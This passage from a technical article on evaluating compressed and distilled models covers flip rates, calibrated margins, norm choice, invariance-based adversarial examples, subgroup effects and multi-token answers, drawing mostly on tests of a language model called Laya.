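| Distilled | 87.4% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 45.0% |

Distillation brought accuracy on familiar items to within 0.6 points of the original model's 88.0 percent and cut the share of decisions that changed from 44 to 9 percent. On the public questions, that share fell only from 62 to 45 percent. Most of the improvement was limited to inputs like those used in training, and Khan and Tiwari did not test whether a broader training set would extend it to other inputs.

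On the new task, training a model to copy the original preserved significantly more of the original's decisions than training it on the labels (p = 0.043). On familiar items, the difference was 1.1 points, which could be chance. The distilled model's probabilities remained badly calibrated, with an error of 31.9 percent on the synthetic sets. Rescaling them with a single temperature, fitted without labels, reduced the error to 1.9 percent. A distilled model may therefore need rescaling before anyone compares its margins with the original's, even if it was trained to reproduce the original's probabilities.

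Retraining can also reduce agreement with the original model. With only eight layers deleted, the shortened model changed 2.5 percent of decisions on familiar items. Distillation raised this to 5.8 percent, while accuracy rose from 87.6 to 88.5 percent. Khan and Tiwari suggest that the shortened model was already a close copy and that training changed weights that did not need to change. An engineer who wants the original's answers should therefore compare the distilled model with the shortened model before retraining.

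### The order of checks for a student

The checks below run roughly from the least computation to the most, and a clear failure at one can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Accuracy.** Test the student and teacher on the same labelled inputs, including the rare cases that matter most. The 14-point loss on seizure recordings would be reason enough to reject a student, whatever its margins.
2. **Agreement with the teacher.** Count changed decisions separately on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For Laya's distilled student, the familiar items alone would have suggested a rate of 9 percent, a fifth of the rate on the public questions.
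3. **Rescaled output margins.** Put both models' logits on a common scale with fitted temperatures, then compare margins input by input. If both the teacher and the student trained at a high temperature, that value is a useful first guess for the student. In the defensive distillation experiment, dividing 482 by 100 gives 4.8, close to the undistilled network's 5.8.
4. **Boundary distance.** Use an attack that does not depend on logit scale, and add a verifier if the student is small enough. This check is necessary even if the teacher is robust and the student has passed the other three, because none of them measures how far the input must change before the student's answer does.

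## When a larger margin does not mean a more robust model

Even if testers put all logits on a common scale and their attacks miss nothing, the model with the larger margins can still be the worse choice. A margin describes one decision on one input under one kind of change. Someone choosing between two models also cares about other inputs, other kinds of change and whole written answers, and wants answers that are correct as well as stable.

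### Test inputs that are easier than real ones

Khan and Tiwari found that Laya's margins depended heavily on the test inputs. The margin between its top two choices was below 1 logit on 4 percent of familiar items but 59 percent of public benchmark questions. Thirty-five compressed versions of Laya changed at least one decision on the familiar items, and all of them changed at least as large a share of decisions on the public questions.

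The choice of inputs can also reverse which compressed version looks better.

| Version of Laya | Decisions changed, familiar items | Decisions changed, public questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6-bit weights | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| Top 6 layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 4-bit weights | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Top 8 layers deleted | 2.5% | 24.2% |

Deleting layers changes fewer decisions than rounding on familiar items in both pairs, but more on public questions. Some of these gaps are small (0.9 and 1.3 percent are 11 and 16 items), and the public questions are an extreme case because Laya never trained on anything like them. Still, a team that tested only familiar items would have no warning that deletion might do worse elsewhere.

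Top-two margins need no labels, so engineers can compare their distribution on live inputs with their distribution on the test set. If small margins are more common on live inputs, the test set probably understates how many decisions will flip. A close match is weaker evidence that the test set's flip rate will hold. On a new task with unfamiliar answer options, only 7 percent of Laya's items had margins below 1, yet 4-bit rounding changed 10.6 percent of decisions. Engineers should therefore also run both models on a sample of live inputs and count the flips, which needs no labels either.

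### Changes that the test left out

The choice of norm can also reverse the ranking of linear classifiers, as it did for some CIFAR-10 networks. The classifier in the earlier example had weights (3, 4) and a logit gap of 3, which gave a distance of 0.6 in the Euclidean norm and 0.43 in the largest-pixel norm. A second classifier with weights (5, 0) and a gap of 2.5 has a distance of 0.5 in both, so the first has the larger distance in the Euclidean norm but the smaller one in the largest-pixel norm. The largest-pixel norm lets both pixels change by the full amount, which can reduce the first classifier's gap more because it relies on both.

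Risse and colleagues found that robustness sometimes carries over between norms in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist largest-pixel changes was more robust in both the largest-pixel and Euclidean norms than one trained for several norms at once. But a third network, trained against Euclidean changes, was more robust than the multi-norm network at a largest-pixel change of 2/255 and less robust at a Euclidean change of 0.1.

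*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. On average, their worst-case robustness over several norms was 23.5 points lower than their robustness in the largest-pixel norm alone. Models trained against attacks that limit the largest pixel change were weakest against attacks that limit the sum of all pixel changes. The 23.5-point drop depends on how large a change the testers allow in each norm.

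It is less clear whether margins predict resistance to blur, noise or bad weather. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) describes a training method that raised margins by 58 percent while logits grew by only 5 percent, so rescaling explains little of that increase. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 46.1 to 51.2 percent for one architecture and from 40.5 to 42.7 percent for another. But the method trains the model to give consistent answers on noisy and blurred images, which directly teaches resistance to those corruptions, so the larger margins may account for only part of the improvement in accuracy.

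In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an image classifier's accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2 to 50.2 percent as the researchers narrowed one of its layers. Its ordinary accuracy fell in step, but its robustness to attacks was low at every width. A test of boundary distance could therefore have given these models similar scores, although some were much more accurate on corrupted images. Because attack robustness was never high, the experiment can't show whether raising it would have helped with corruption.

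A model can do well on new photographs without resisting artificial corruption, and vice versa. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. CLIP models did better than standard ImageNet models on seven collections of photographs that differ from ImageNet's in natural ways, but not on artificially corrupted images. Training a model to resist attacks can also make it worse on new data, particularly when a misleading cue, such as a typical background, no longer predicts the label. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reached this conclusion, as earlier work had, but found exceptions when the attacks used in training were small.

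*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites two earlier findings that partly reconcile this evidence: robustness to artificial corruptions correlates only weakly with robustness to natural shifts, but the correlation becomes much stronger when the tests cover a broad range of corruptions. The study trained 1,440 classifiers only against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, then tested each on unaltered images, on attacks in three norms and on 11 common kinds of damage, including snow, blur and JPEG compression. Before releasing a model, a team can draw up a similar list of tests from the changes it expects in use. It should report each result separately, because a good average can hide a failure on a kind of damage that matters.

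### A model that keeps its answer when it should change

Measuring robustness by boundary distance counts every unchanged answer as a success, but a large enough change to an image can turn a 3 into a 5. If the model still answers "3", its answer is stable but wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example, because the model's answer stays the same when it should change.

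The argument starts from ε*, the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different true label. Norms are a crude measure of what people see, so some harmless changes are larger than ε*. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a Euclidean change of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A model that is robust only up to ε* may fail on these larger harmless changes, but one that is robust beyond ε* must misclassify the image whose true label has changed, so no single limit avoids both errors.

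A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but it is hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as the classification task. With such a distance, one could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

Researchers tested the argument on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, an algorithm found a similar-looking training image of a different digit and rotated or shifted it slightly to improve the match. It then changed the original to look more like that image, within a limit on how much each pixel could change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4, at least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original for 37 percent of the automatic images and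 88 percent of the handmade ones.

The researchers gave these images to a network with a certified accuracy of 87 percent at the same limit. On the automatic images, the network gave the original digit 96 percent of the time but agreed with the human labellers only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with the labellers 12 percent of the time. The proof behind the certificate is sound, but it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, and on many of these images the unchanged answer is wrong.

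Robust training made this kind of error more common. On images altered within a limit of 0.3 so that they showed a different digit, an undefended network's labels matched people's labels 33 percent of the time, while those of a network trained against changes of that size never did. Even networks trained against changes smaller than 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

These results weaken the earlier argument for testing MNIST at 0.3, that the closest pair of images with different labels differs by 0.88. That figure covers only images in the collection, where every digit is centred and straightened. A model can learn cues that work on these images and also survive large changes. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but is much less useful for handwriting in general. Rotating and shifting the training images made robust networks agree with people more often,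 but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried to train a network against both kinds of error. They used 500 of the automatically generated images, which ten people had relabeled because the algorithm's labels proved unreliable. They tested on the handmade images.

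| Training | Accuracy under an ordinary attack | Accuracy when the true digit may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| On attacked images | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| On both kinds at once | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds gives a better balance but doesn't match the best result in either column. Each column is based on about 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

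The problem also affects CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool a robust network. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10 percent of attacked images. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 74 percent, and they predict that accuracy would level off near 90 percent with larger networks and more data. A model that scored well above 90 percent would probably be keeping the original label on some images that people think it no longer fits.

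Testers can guard against this with two extra measurements. First, they can ask people to label images altered by various amounts, to find the size of change at which the original labels stop fitting. They can end the robustness curve at that size and cap each distance there when averaging, so that a model gets no credit for stability beyond it. Second, because excessive invariance can begin below the cap, they need to measure how often each model changes its answer correctly when a small edit changes the right answer. For text, people can write such edits by hand, for instance by adding the word "not".

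### Groups that an average hides

Suppose seizure detector A has a robust accuracy of 80 percent on both common and rare seizure types. Detector B reaches 85 percent on the common types but 40 percent on the rare ones. If a tenth of the recordings show rare types, B's overall robust accuracy is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 40 = 80.5 percent. B ranks above A, although its robust accuracy for patients with rare seizures is half of A's.

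Robustly trained image classifiers often have such differences between classes. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a strongly margin-consistent model and a weakly consistent one. In the strongly consistent model, the logit margins showed the same differences between classes as the boundary distances did, and ranked images well within each class. In the weakly consistent model, the logit margins did not reflect the differences in robustness, and how well they ranked images varied greatly from class to class. A tester who wants to compare classes by logit margin should therefore attack a sample from each class and check the rank correlation within each class, not just across the whole test set.

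Compression can also affect groups unequally. When Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya's weights to 4 bits with one rounding scale per output channel, the share of decisions that changed was 6.1 percentage points higher on multilingual and mixed-language items than on the rest (95 percent interval 2.5 to 9.6). With a separate scale for every 32 weights, the difference was 1.5 points and could have been due to chance. The overall share of changed decisions also fell, from 9.6 to 5.5 percent, with the finer scale, but readers can't tell from the overall rates that users of other languages have the most to gain from it.

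Small groups give imprecise results. For Laya's 89 questions that ask for a rating, the interval for the channel-scale version's flip rate ran from 1.5 points below to 13.5 points above its rate on other items. Even if none of 100 items in a group flips, the true flip rate could be as high as 3 percent. A team should choose the groups that matter before it sees any results and collect extra inputs for the rare ones. If it searches dozens of small groups afterwards, some will look fragile by chance.

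### Answers made of many tokens

A language model makes one decision per token, and each decision depends on the tokens before it. Suppose a customer asks whether they can return a laptop after 40 days, and two models give the same 20-token reply, beginning with "Yes". The table shows their top-two margins in logits.

| Decision | Model A | Model B | Effect if the runner-up wins |
|---|---|---|---|
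| "Yes" over "No" | 0.3 | 3.0 | the answer reverses, and so does the explanation |
| "because" over "since" | 0.1 | 0.1 | only the wording changes |
| Average of the other 18 tokens | 5.0 | 4.5 | small for most tokens |
| Average of all 20 tokens | 4.5 | 4.2 | |

Model A has the larger average margin, and the smallest margin is 0.1 in both models. But if quantisation adds noise of 0.5 logits, A's "Yes" has a 27 percent chance of becoming "No", while B's has almost none. Neither measure shows this difference, because only the "Yes" or "No" decision matters here, the average mixes it with the others, and the smallest margin belongs to a harmless choice between synonyms.

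Adding up the margins of a reply's tokens does not give a margin for its answer either. If "No" replaces "Yes", the margins for the later tokens no longer apply, because they were measured in a reply that began with "Yes". The log-probabilities of the tokens do add up to the log-probability of the whole reply, so a tester can compute a gap between two complete replies. But this gap is not a margin for the answer, because a greedy decoder doesn't always produce the more probable of two complete texts, and the same answer can be worded in many ways.

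A longer reply is also more likely to contain a flipped token. If each of 200 tokens had an independent 0.5 percent chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip would be 63 percent. This figure is only a rough guide, because disagreements came in clusters in Felicio's tests of speculative decoding. Felicio's flip rates also compare two models after identical text, so they don't show how one changed token alters the rest of a reply.

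To find the tokens that matter, a tester can force the runner-up token wherever the margin is small, let the model finish the reply, and see whether the final answer changes. In the example, this would distinguish "Yes" from "because". To compare the two models, the tester should give both the same prompts, several times each if they sample, and compare the conclusions of their complete replies rather than the wording. An agent may recover from a wrong step, so the tester should record its errors along the way as well as the outcome.

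### Keeping old decisions and getting them right

A more accurate model has to change some of the old model's decisions. If accuracy rises from 88 to 93 percent, at least 5 percent of decisions must differ. An update that keeps 99 percent of the old decisions can therefore raise accuracy by at most one percentage point.

As in other compressed models, Laya's wrong answers changed more often than its right ones. Averaged over nine compressed versions, 11.5 percent of the wrong answers changed, compared with 1.7 percent of the right ones. On the 800 public questions, 4-bit rounding changed 171 decisions. Of these, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right and 71 from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy fell by only half a point. The original answered 63 percent of the questions wrong, and a copy that preserved every decision would have kept those errors.

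To learn whether the changes are improvements, a tester only needs to label the inputs on which the two models disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those inputs don't affect the difference in accuracy. For the 4-bit version of Laya, this would mean labelling 171 questions instead of 800.

Labels also help in interpreting changes in margin. If an update narrows the top-two margin on a wrong answer because the correct option's score has moved closer to the top score, the model has improved, but a report of lost top-two margins would list the change as a decline. The output margin is negative for a wrong answer, so it would rise towards zero and the change would be recorded as a gain.
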